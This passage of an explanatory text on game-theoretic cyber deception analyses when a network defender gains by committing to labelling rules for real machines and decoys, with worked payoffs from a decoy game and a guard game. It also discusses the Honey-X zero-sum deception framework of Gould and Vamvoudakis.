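| 30 decoys, label A | 0 | 5 |

The defender would gain 11 by relabelling an exposed real machine and 5 by relabelling a decoy as bait. If it moved all the exposed machines to label A, that label would cover the whole network, the attacker would attack everything, and the defender's payoff would return to −5.5.

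Commitment has to cover both real machines and decoys. If a fixed rule binds only the real machines, the defender gives the decoys whichever label the attacker attacks most, so they never keep a label that the attacker avoids. If the rule binds only the decoys, the defender moves exposed real machines to the decoys' label until the attacker attacks that label too. The defender gets −5.5 in both cases.

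Committing to a rule also helps the defender when disguise is costly. With costs of 5.5 and 1, pooling on "looks real" gives the defender −5.8. If it instead committed to making all 30 decoys and 44 of the real machines look real, and the other 26 real machines look like decoys, the attacker would leave whatever looked real and attack the rest, giving the defender −3.89. The defender does worse on those 26 machines than if they looked real, but disguising them raises the share of decoys among the machines that look real.

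In the guard game with 30% strong defenders and $k = 1$, the semi-separating equilibrium has 30 strong and 30 weak defenders out of 100 showing a guard. The attacker attacks half of those showing a guard and everyone who hides, so the average defender gets 1.3. If all the defenders could commit together to the same displays, the attacker would still be indifferent about attacking those who show a guard and could leave them all alone. The average would rise to $(30 \times 3 + 30 \times 2 + 40 \times 1)/100 = 1.9$. The commitment would have to bind the 40 weak defenders who hide, because each would gain 1 by showing a guard. The others would have no reason to break it.

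### When commitment is a fair assumption

Commitment is a reasonable assumption when something outside the defender's control fixes the message. Xu and colleagues treat a normal machine as a "commitment type" because its workload determines how busy it looks. The term comes from the theory of reputation and means a player whose behaviour is fixed in advance. Commitment could also be reasonable for software that assigns labels by a fixed rule, if operators can't override the rule for a machine they care about.

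The same model also makes an assumption about commitment that is easier to doubt, which is that both players know the share of honeypots and the defender can't change it. With the simulation's numbers, when the defender sets the share just above the upper threshold, each honeypot gives the defender a payoff of −5, because running one costs 5 and the information it collects only offsets the cost of looking busy. The honeypots are worth having only because they deter attacks on normal machines, so a defender who could secretly switch some off would save 5 on each until attackers noticed.

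The attacker must also know the rule, and may not be able to learn it from experience. In the decoy game, an attacker finds out whether a machine is real by attacking it. Under the best rule, nobody attacks machines with label A, so nobody collects evidence about how many of them are decoys. A defender could gradually move exposed machines to that label without leaving a record, and an attacker who suspected this would have no reason to trust the label. Commitment is therefore a poor assumption when an intruder sees a network only once or an operator can relabel machines by hand.

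A committed defender should also leave a margin. At exactly 44 sheltered machines, one extra real machine under label A would make attacking that label worthwhile. Sheltering 40 instead lowers the defender's payoff from −2.16 to −2.6, but an attacker would then lose about 0.86 per machine by attacking everything with label A.

A defender can move first without being bound by a rule. In *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025), the defender knows the true payoffs and announces altered ones, within a limit that both sides know. The attacker then chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. The defender doesn't have to follow the strategy its announcement implies, and it would gain nothing by changing its actual move, which is already a best reply to what the attacker does.

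Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that an attacker who guards against the worst deception within the limit behaves exactly like one who believes the announcement, which is why the defender can benefit. This attacker has no prior over the true payoffs and doesn't consider which defenders would make such an announcement. The attacker in the decoy game does consider this, so a defender there needs a binding rule to do better than −5.5.
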